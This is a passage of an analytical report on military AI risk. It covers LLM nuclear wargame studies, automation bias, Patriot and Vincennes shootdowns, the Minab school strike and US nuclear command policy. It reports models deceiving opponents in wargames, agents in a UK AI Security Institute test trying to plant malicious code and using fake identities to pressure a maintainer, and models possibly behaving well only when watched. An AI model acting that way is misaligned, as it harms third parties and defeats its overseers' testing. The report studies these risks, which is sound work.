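GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the neutral scenario, nuclear strikes made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions. The eight countries together take hundreds of actions in two weeks, so this is an average of 1.2 nuclear strikes per simulation. For GPT-4-Base, the figures were about 7% of actions and 20 strikes per simulation. GPT-4-Base wrote "We have it! Let's use it" as its explanation for one nuclear attack.

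Rivera and colleagues warn that GPT-4-Base doesn't represent the models that companies release. The other four models date from 2023, so they no longer do either. However, Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with 12 later models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

Others think the problem is easy to fix. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the neutral scenario with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. They then added an instruction of under 50 words to the prompt of about 1,800 words, telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting. The average escalation score fell by 57%, and the model stopped launching nuclear strikes. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers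 are, reduced the score by up to 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature.

Elbaum and Panter's results show that some of the alarming behaviour came from careless prompting, which a trained staff could avoid. But the countries still escalated over the 14 days, though more slowly. If a fifty-word instruction can make a model much more peaceful, a different instruction of that length could presumably make it more warlike. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals, and a commander who thought they hadn't might delete the extra instruction.

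### Comparing models with human experts

None of this shows whether a model is more dangerous than a person in the same role. To test that, Stanford University researchers divided 214 people from academic, intelligence, military and government backgrounds into 48 teams (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, *Human vs. Machine*, 2024). Each team advised the US president during a fictional crisis in which small Chinese militia boats confront an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams, with 80 games in each configuration.

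In the first move, the teams had to recommend rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second, they learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice and that it had misfired, causing casualties on the Chinese side. The second move was therefore an exercise in responding to an unintended engagement, although it was run by a university rather than a defence ministry. The players had to plan for the diplomatic and military aftermath, but did not have to work out how to shut down a weapon that was still firing.

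The models chose about half of the 21 possible actions as often as the human experts did. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, came closest, matching the experts on 16 actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, so they were not more aggressive in every respect. But GPT-3.5 was more willing than the other two models to fire at the Chinese boats and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically. It fired more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

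The models were also poor at imitating a team of people. Their simulated advisers rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". The team made about the same choices whether the prompt described every adviser as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath. These models could therefore badly mislead an armed force that used them to predict how a foreign cabinet would argue, even if the final decisions looked reasonable.

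### Nuclear crises in 2026

Newer models are better at strategy but do not seem more peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London reports on 21 games, with 329 turns in total, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced its intended action. It then secretly chose one of 30 options, which did not have to match the announcement.

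The models used deception when it gave them an advantage. In low-stakes moves, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, which built up trust, but once it reached the nuclear options, it usually went further than it had announced. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side crossed Payne's threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a battle. This count may slightly overstate nuclear use, because two of the options above the threshold are only threats or preparations to strike cities.

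All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme move, which the game's software then escalated to simulate an accident. The opponent could not tell that the escalation was accidental. Real commanders would face the same difficulty if an autonomous weapon hit the wrong target in a crisis.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from symbolic gestures to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but the rules of the game explain much of it. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory option gained territory, and a side with enough territory won outright, so a player that kept making concessions would have lost.

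Some of the prompts also strongly encouraged nuclear war. In one scenario, the enemy was about to launch and failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". GPT-5.2 was quite restrained in games without a deadline, and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight and crossed the tactical threshold every time. Payne attributes the change mainly to time pressure. However, the games with deadlines also had different plots, including the imminent enemy attack and a threat to execute the country's leaders, which may explain part of the change.

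Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country facing an enemy without nuclear weapons. Touchent told the models that the country's leaders expected to win and that the enemy could not retaliate, and did not mention civilians or ethics. Each model made the decision 30 times in each of three situations and four languages. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear strike in at least 93% of runs in every condition, even when its side was already winning easily.

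Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions depended much more on the language. When its side was winning, it launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In a follow-up with an English prompt, telling Claude to reason in Japanese instead of English reduced the launch rate from 93% to 37%. When reasoning in Japanese, it often mentioned the moral consequences of killing millions of people, which the prompt had not mentioned.

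This supports the idea that models absorb attitudes to nuclear war from what people have written. Rivera and colleagues suggested that their models escalated because scholars of international relations write more about escalation than about de-escalation. Payne similarly points to Cold War books that treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable. He also suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, but a lack of fear alone can't explain why the same model is more cautious in Japanese.

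Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The launch rates may therefore partly reflect how models play to win a game, which does not necessarily predict how they would act in a real conflict.

The largest of these experiments found the least nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 short scenarios, about half of them on escalation. Experts at CSIS wrote the scenarios and worked with the company Scale AI to collect about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but the models chose to threaten their use far more often, in 8% to 22% of answers.

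| Experiment | Models | Size | Nuclear choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 | 10 simulations per model and scenario | Strikes were 0% to 0.21% of actions, or about 7% without safety training |
| Payne | 3 | 21 games | At least one side crossed the tactical threshold in 95% of games |
| Touchent | 9 | 30 runs per model, situation and language | Launches in 0% to 100% of runs |
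| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | About 380,000 answers, on escalation and other topics | Use in under 2% of escalation answers, threats in 8% to 22% |

These percentages are not directly comparable, since some are shares of single actions and others are shares of whole games. A player with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each of 40 turns would use them in more than half of its games. Even so, the set-up clearly matters a great deal. GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments from 2026. It launched almost every time in Touchent's experiment, crossed the tactical threshold in 64% of its games in Payne's, and hardly ever used nuclear weapons in the one by Jensen and colleagues.

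A headquarters that wanted to use GPT-5.2 would therefore have to test the exact system it planned to install, with its own prompts and documents, rather than rely on a general judgment of how warlike the model is. It should also ask each question more than once. Jensen and colleagues gave each model every prompt five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would get a confident recommendation without knowing that the next one might be the opposite.

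The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. This may not be a fault, because the two countries' real strategies differ. But the study had no human comparison group, so it is unclear how often experts would have made the same choices.

In all these wargames, the models did their assigned job of playing a leader or an adviser and trying to win. The results are about bad advice, which is dangerous mainly when people follow it without enough checking. Nobody ordered the models to stop, so the experiments provide no evidence about rogue behaviour. They also provide very little evidence about the drones and missiles now in service, which do not run on these models.

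### Do soldiers trust machines too much?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, and finds that the West Point group was less prone to automation bias and had a more accurate view of what AI could do. It describes these results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Earlier research on AI and national security decisions, such as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), had left open whether soldiers are as prone to the bias as civilians.

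The paper credits training in decision-making and in AI. That explanation is plausible, and it is encouraging because an armed force can train more people. But West Point also selects its students carefully, so they may have been harder to fool before they arrived. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train a randomly chosen half of a group and compare the two halves.

An experiment also can't easily reproduce the effects of months of routine. The imaginary targeting staff who approve 400 suggestions in a shift rejected one in ten when they started. Someone who tested them in their first week would have correctly found healthy scepticism, but that finding would not have held months later.

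The result fits Horowitz's view that training and incentives protect ordinary soldiers from automation bias, but it does not address his worry about senior leaders. *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges that some failures may come from decisions at the top of a military organisation rather than from an operator who trusts an automated system too much, and suggests studying these failures with teams in a laboratory.

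The Stanford wargame was a team experiment of roughly this kind. The researchers told some human teams that the new AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not. They also varied how well its crew was trained. Neither factor had a statistically significant effect on what the experts recommended, though with only 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. This less noticed result is still worrying, because people who were properly weighing the risk of an unintended engagement should surely have been stricter about a less accurate weapon with a poorly trained crew.

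### Rogue behaviour in tests of general-purpose models

An incident during testing in the summer of 2026 was closer to Hamilton's story. On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that some AI agents had targeted real people and organisations on the internet during a cybersecurity challenge. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to put pressure on the person who had to approve it. The institute says that no harm resulted.

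The institute ran the challenge 122 times and found unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, or 8%. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* reports that 17 of the 19 actions catalogued came from a single model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The other two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Seven models took part, so the 8% figure averages over models with very different rates. If the institute divided the runs about equally, Mythos 5 had only 17 or 18 and must have taken unsanctioned actions in a large share of them.

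The agents' behaviour closely resembled that of Hamilton's drone. In both cases, a system with a legitimate goal targeted a human whose decision stood in its way. But the agents tried to manipulate a stranger, not their operator, and they were still trying to solve the problem they had been given. Their behaviour was not clearly rogue, because it involved a forbidden method more than a new aim. That distinction might not matter to a commander whose agent had attacked a hospital in a neutral country.

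Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that the agents had internet access and that the institute had switched off the filters that normally prevent misuse for cyberattacks. Ordinary customers do not get the models in that form, so the results exaggerate the risk from a chatbot in an office. They may be a better guide to military use, because a unit that breaks into enemy networks would need agents that can reach other computers and don't refuse to attack them.

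One charitable explanation is that the agents didn't realise their targets were real. That was also possible in four earlier incidents that Anthropic has examined, in which testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left it online. Actually blocking its internet access would have prevented those incidents, whatever Claude believed. Anthropic searched its records for other cases, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found none as serious.

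The explanation fits the British case less well, because the institute had given the agents internet access on purpose. Anthropic left that incident out of its review and said it planned to assess it separately.

Asking a model how it would behave is a poor substitute for testing it, because a model could answer questions about the law of war very well and then act contrary to those answers halfway through a task. To check for this, a tester has to give the model a real task in which a forbidden shortcut is available and watch what it does.

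Even in a realistic test, a capable model might behave well only because it suspected that it was being watched. Testers of a Harpy only have to worry about whether the test range is realistic, because the weapon cannot suspect that it is being tested.

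## Accidents and combat use of automated weapons

Armed forces have used automated weapons in combat for decades, and some of those weapons have killed the wrong people. The best-documented cases are from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries fired on two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control van and several missile launchers. Its software uses features such as speed and flight path to classify what the radar detects. The battery can then fire automatically or leave the decision to the crew. In 2003 the batteries had orders to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars as the Harpy does.

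### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry later reconstructed what happened:

1. The Tornado descended towards the base, which also brought it towards a Patriot battery. The software compared its flight path with stored criteria and classified it as an anti-radiation missile.
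2. The battery sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The Tornado's IFF was not working, so no answer came.
3. The crew's screen showed the symbol for a missile coming straight at them. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they could not easily check with a headquarters that had a wider view.
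4. They had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, and both men in the Tornado died.

The crew approved the shot with almost nothing to check it against. The symbol on the screen was the software's own classification, and the lack of an IFF reply could have meant either a missile or a friendly aircraft with broken equipment. According to press coverage in the AI Incident Database, the board found the criteria for an anti-radiation missile "very broad" because they covered the many models available worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq. It also thought the American rules of engagement did too little to protect a friendly aircraft from this mistake. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

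Eleven days later, on 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot. This time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), Patriot units had been keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution after the Tornado's loss. When the false missile appeared, a headquarters told the battery to bring its launchers to ready. The battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered it to.

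The Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same month, so the Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects in the sky at 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, false alarms can make up a large share of all alarms even when the software rarely makes mistakes. If it misidentified one friendly flight in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of all its alarms would be wrong. In an attack by 900 missiles, the same four errors would make up less than 1 percent of the alarms.

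The army had designed the Patriot system and trained its operators for that heavier attack. Operation was largely automatic and crews learned to trust the software, so automation bias was close to official doctrine. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) drew on more than 35 years of work with the Patriot and similar systems as an army psychologist. CNAS, which published his account, attributes the shootdowns to "a complex mix of human and machine failures".

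Some of the remedies were simple. Commanders barred crews from using the fully automatic modes and told pilots to use a more reliable, unencrypted form of IFF, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon testing, suggested to the Los Angeles Times that crews needed much stricter rules for firing if the Patriot could not tell an aircraft from a missile, since the coalition "ruled the skies" and almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be friendly.

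The Defense Science Board recommended deeper changes: safe corridors for returning aircraft, better links between air-defence systems, and more control for operators, which would require new software, displays and training. It was also "puzzled" that the military had never properly fixed the encrypted IFF, one cause of the deaths, even though the Pentagon already knew from many training exercises that it performed poorly.

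Such accidents continued after the reforms. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* recounts how an American warship mistook a US Navy Super Hornet for a Houthi missile and shot it down over the Red Sea in December 2024. Both crew members ejected safely.

### The USS Vincennes

Operators can also make mistakes even when a system's data are correct. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when its crew detected an aircraft taking off from Iran. The ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but sailors in the control room told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and linked it with a code that Iranian fighters used. The captain had only a few minutes to decide, and he ordered the crew to fire. The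 aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, and all 290 people aboard died.

The navy's inquiry concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread accurate data. The displays made misreading easier because they gave altitude as a number, so a sailor had to remember the last number and compare it with the new one to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

More operator control, which the Defense Science Board called for, would not have helped on the Vincennes, because the crew already had full control. Full automation might not have helped either, since Aegis had the correct altitude but did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. A human in the loop protects against a machine's errors only if that person has separate information and enough time and calm to use it. The Patriot crew had no separate information, and the Vincennes crew had plenty but misread it.

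### Drone boats, Libya and Ukraine

In August 2025 Reuters reported that a US Navy drone boat had stalled during a test off California and that, while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. A few weeks earlier, a Navy drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters had videos of the collision but relied on unnamed sources for its explanation, a mixture of software failures and human error.

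The boat that sped off without a command had an ordinary malfunction, of the kind that careful testing is supposed to find. It is the most literal loss of control in this record, but it fits none of the four meanings well, because the boat attacked nobody, no outsider had seized it, and it was pursuing no aim. A successful test does not rule out later malfunctions. In an earlier trial off Virginia, half a dozen uncrewed boats had performed so well that sources described the trial to the Center for Public Integrity as a major milestone.

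It is unclear whether an autonomous attack took place in Libya in 2020. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that drones and other weapons had "hunted down" the retreating forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. It named the Turkish-made Kargu-2 as one of these weapons and said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Some news outlets took this to be the first time a machine had killed people autonomously. But the panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or show that one had been in autonomous mode. The manufacturer's chief executive said the drone could not attack until an operator pressed a button. Even if the news outlets were right, the drones did what their owners wanted, so nobody lost control of them.

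The war in Ukraine has produced far more cases, but the evidence is not much better. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had carried out attacks on a small scale without a human operator. The main evidence is the company's own statement, and it has a product to sell. Footage of a drone diving at a truck can't confirm the claim, because it looks the same whether a person or a program chose the truck.

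Some developers are less impressed with the technology. One of them, Matviyuk, told Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. These misses waste drones but do not kill the wrong people. However, lowering the detection threshold to catch more hidden trucks would probably also lead to more attacks on tractors.

### The Iran campaign and the school at Minab

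On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, has named at least 157 people who died there, including 123 children. The school was on the same block as Revolutionary Guard navy buildings, which were lawful targets, as Just Security explains.

As of June, the United States had not officially admitted causing the deaths, according to Airwars. But a US official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation pointed to an American strike. Another official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school.

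There is good evidence that the US military used AI in its war on Iran. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior American officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. A press article, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relays reports that Anthropic's Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

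No public evidence shows that Maven or Claude suggested the school as a target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed humans. Two more detailed accounts support them, but both rely on anonymous sources or leaks from the investigation.

According to one of these accounts, from the Los Angeles Times, an analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike and wrote a note about them, but it went unread because the military's systems did not share information. In the other, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that their intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush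 to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the warnings were built into the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets.

If these accounts are right, people overruled software that had flagged a problem, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias. The missiles went where the Americans aimed them, but the engagement was still unintended because they had mistaken the building for a military one. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, notes that American forces made the same kind of error in Afghanistan in August 2021, when a strike on misidentified people killed ten civilians, including seven children. It argues that the problem is not whether the Pentagon used AI.

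AI may nevertheless have contributed indirectly. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, although many people were working at once and officers had probably studied some of the sites for years. Software can produce candidates much faster than analysts can study new satellite photographs of them, and as the queue of unchecked targets grows, people are more tempted to skip the checks. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happened at Minab. Better software might have prevented the strike by finding the analyst's old note and attaching it to the target.

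AI may also fail by misidentifying objects. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures predate the present system and measure only how well it recognized objects in images. They have little bearing on Minab, where the building existed and the mistake was about its use.

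The official investigation might settle AI's role, but it has stalled. A general from outside Central Command, which was running the war, submitted a report in April, and the command has held it since. By early July, the Pentagon had also not ordered the standard full review of the intelligence. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation replaced that review, and attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed more study. Cohen's sources complained that the command had "locked down" interviews that could help officers still ordering strikes avoid the same mistake. President Trump said he didn't think there could be a conclusive report.

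On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), on the wider use of AI in targeting. The commission is a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that can hold hearings but cannot write laws. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Patriot crew's minute is better evidence for this concern than Minab, where people apparently had the warning they needed.

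### Are such accidents inevitable?

The Hornet's loss fits a theory of the sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. The parts of a complex system affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one event triggers the next too quickly for anyone to step in.

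A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely spreads before somebody notices. A Patriot battery under attack is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow also warned that safety devices can cause accidents because they add complexity. For example, putting the launchers on standby was a sensible precaution, and automatic mode was sensible against a heavy attack, but combining the two turned an order to get ready into an order to fire.

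Other scholars replied that disciplined organisations can keep such accidents rare. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, which were dangerous and complicated but had far fewer disasters than Perrow's theory seemed to predict. People trained constantly and checked one another's work. A junior sailor who saw a hazard on deck could stop flights, and crews reported their own mistakes because they did not expect to be punished.

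Rear Admiral David Hahn, who ran the navy's research office and had served on a nuclear submarine, had a similar view of automation. He told the Center for Public Integrity that people are often too slow to stop a reactor's chain reaction, so they depend on the machine to make the plant safe and then "go recover it". He thought the new AI systems were fundamentally the same.

The two theories are difficult to test against each other because Perrow's supporters can count every accident as confirmation, while their opponents can always say that the organisation was not disciplined enough. The Patriot's record fits both. Batteries shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,000, but over enough flights such an accident was almost certain. The most useful evidence is that the military knew the IFF was faulty and did not fix it. A disciplined organisation would have done so, and in this case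 at least, accepting the accident as inevitable would have been a mistake.

Minab also looks like a failure of discipline, because the strike did not have to happen within seconds. Commanders could have removed the old targets from the first day's list and checked them later. The aftermath is just as worrying for the Berkeley school's view, which depends on people learning from errors. The military cannot learn well while it keeps its findings even from officers still choosing targets. The Senate's defence bill includes a repository of failures and near misses, which would help if units reported to it honestly.

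### Swarms that act faster than people

A swarm of drones would have both of Perrow's properties, complex interactions and tight coupling, and two opposing swarms would have them to a greater degree. Each side's engineers can study how their own drones interact, but not how the two swarms would interact, because they don't have the enemy's software.

Two drone swarms with orders to return fire could start a battle that nobody wanted, even if every drone but one followed its orders correctly. For example, while the swarms are shadowing each other over a strait, one drone might mistake a flash of sunlight for a missile launch and shoot. If each shot provokes two in reply and every reply takes half a second, the tenth round of replies, five seconds later, will contain 1,024 shots.

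A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to something they see, and much longer to understand it. Robert Work, who had wanted people to stay in control, sounded less certain in a later interview with the Center for Public Integrity. At machine speed, he asked, "at what point is the human an impediment?" He concluded that people could not keep up and would have to delegate to machines.

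In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require a window of at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defensive systems that must react at once. Five seconds might give a person time to stop a chain reaction, but it is far too short to work out whether a building is a school.

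Financial markets provide some evidence for this. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. But the exchange could stop every trader at once, and no one can do that to two opposing armed forces. If only one side's drones wait, the other side's drones may destroy them. The exemption for defensive systems would also cover many of the weapons in the imaginary strait, since each swarm classifies its own actions as defensive.

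Disciplined organisations usually reduce this danger through constant practice, but that works less well here. A carrier's crew launches aircraft every day and learns from each mistake, whereas two hostile swarms might meet for the first time in a real crisis, running software that engineers had updated the week before. It would therefore be safer to loosen the coupling in advance, by keeping the swarms farther apart, giving each drone little ammunition, or allowing it to return fire only at the drone that shot. These limits could keep a first mistaken shot from becoming a battle, though they would not prevent the shot itself. Commanders will notice, however, that a swarm with little ammunition is less useful in a deliberate war.

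### What older weapons reveal about newer models

The documented accidents are mostly unintended engagements, and automation bias contributed to at least one of them, the shooting down of a Tornado by a Patriot battery. Losing control to an outsider is rarer and harder to confirm. In 2011 Iran captured an American surveillance drone and said that it had taken over the controls, while American officials blamed a malfunction. None of these cases involves rogue behaviour, and no account suggests that a Patriot resisted an operator's order to stop.

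That record is good evidence about Patriots. If a battery had tracked 30,000 aircraft without ever resisting a command, a standard statistical rule would give about 95% confidence that it resists less than once in 10,000 tracks. But the rule assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, so it doesn't apply if someone replaces the software with a different kind.

Americans for Responsible Innovation stresses that the Patriot and Aegis follow fixed "if this, then that" rules, so engineers can trace an error to the rule that produced it. The board of inquiry could identify the criteria by which the Patriot classified a Tornado as a missile, and engineers could then narrow them. General-purpose models, like other trained models, have no such list of criteria. They may also fail without warning when conditions change, as when software trained on aerial pictures of Houston has to interpret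 pictures of Russia.

Software that makes mistakes has not gone rogue, even if its workings are opaque. Neither the Patriot nor the Harpy could deceive its operators, but the agents in the British cybersecurity test did try to manipulate a person. The fact that no Patriot has gone rogue in decades of use therefore provides almost no reassurance about a headquarters that lets a general-purpose model choose targets.

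## AI and the decision to launch nuclear weapons

In the films, people give Skynet control of nuclear weapons before it shows any sign of disobedience. Official policy comes closest to the plot on this point, because several American documents reject removing people from the launch decision as dangerous. These documents deal with handing over control of the weapons and barely address a network that resists shutdown.

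### From the sensors to the launch order

If an enemy fired nuclear missiles at the United States, the response would have four steps:

1. Satellites detect the heat of the rockets, and radars pick up the missiles some minutes later.
2. Officers assess whether the signals show a real attack, and how large it is.
3. The president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, confers with advisers and decides.
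4. Staff send out a coded order, and crews in missile silos, submarines and bombers check that it is genuine before they carry it out.

An intercontinental missile takes half an hour to arrive. A president who wanted to launch before the first warheads landed might have ten minutes of that time to decide, or less if the missiles came from a submarine near the coast.

Several commands share the first two steps. In 2025, before he became head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), Admiral Richard Correll wrote that Space Command manages the sensors, a joint command with Canada gives warning of attack, and STRATCOM, which runs the nuclear forces, is responsible for assessing missile threats. His account appears in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*.

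AI is most likely to be used in these two steps. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that existing warning systems already detect and track launches semi-automatically, and that human operators interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or detect a faulty sensor. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence, and find connections that analysts might miss.

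Software can learn what a missile looks like from many test flights and space launches, but it has no examples of a nuclear missile attack on the United States because there has never been one. A program that dismissed every past warning of such an attack would have been right every time. Agahi points out that judging whether a launch is a threat also depends on political and military context that the software may lack.

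AI could also be used in the later steps. Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons. He said in a July speech that some advocates want AI to help commanders, including the president, choose among nuclear options (Arms Control Association, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). At the fourth step, AI could protect the communications network from hackers.

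In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) write that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work in the Pentagon's use of AI, although some nuclear work continues, such as AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear communications.

STRATCOM's recent commanders have presented AI as support for people. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton insisted that people must keep making the decisions, and said that advanced AI and data analysis "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". Correll, his successor, went further in March 2026, saying that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and helped with "the analysis and interpretation of vast data streams". Officers also interpret data at the second step, but Correll did not specify which data he meant, so he may have been talking about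 routine intelligence rather than warnings of an attack. That summer he listed AI among the Pentagon's additions while it replaced its missiles, submarines and bombers, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*.

### American commitments from 2022 to 2024

The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* makes the broadest American promise. It commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Executing" covers the fourth step. "Informing" is more unusual because it extends the promise back to the warning and assessment the president relies on. The review does not define which actions are critical. Presumably, an officer would have to confirm that an attack was under way, but nobody would have to approve the software's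 reading of each radar echo.

In October 2024 the Biden administration turned this policy into a prohibition. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* explains that Biden's memorandum on AI came with a subsidiary document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework prohibited agencies from using AI "with the intent or purpose" of removing the human from these nuclear actions. The ban would not apply if officers gradually stopped questioning a warning system because it was usually right, since nobody would have intended to remove them.

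Another part of the framework partly filled this gap by requiring agencies to develop training and other processes against automation bias whenever AI was the main basis for a decision that could seriously endanger national security. This requirement would surely have covered a program that officers used to determine whether missiles were coming.

In a joint statement in November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025). Scharre and Depp call China's public agreement a valuable first step. However, the statement has no means of verification, and it covers only the decision itself, so either country could automate its warning system and still honour it.

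In December 2024, Congress included a provision on AI and nuclear weapons in the defence act for fiscal 2025. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked it to Biden and Xi's position. Under the U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, it is US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions, or the checks that show an order really came from the command authorities. Those checks guard against forged orders from outsiders, which could be as dangerous as a machine that doesn't follow orders. But the law omits the review's word "informing", and the same section supports using AI to make early warning networks more secure.

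### What remains after NSPM-11

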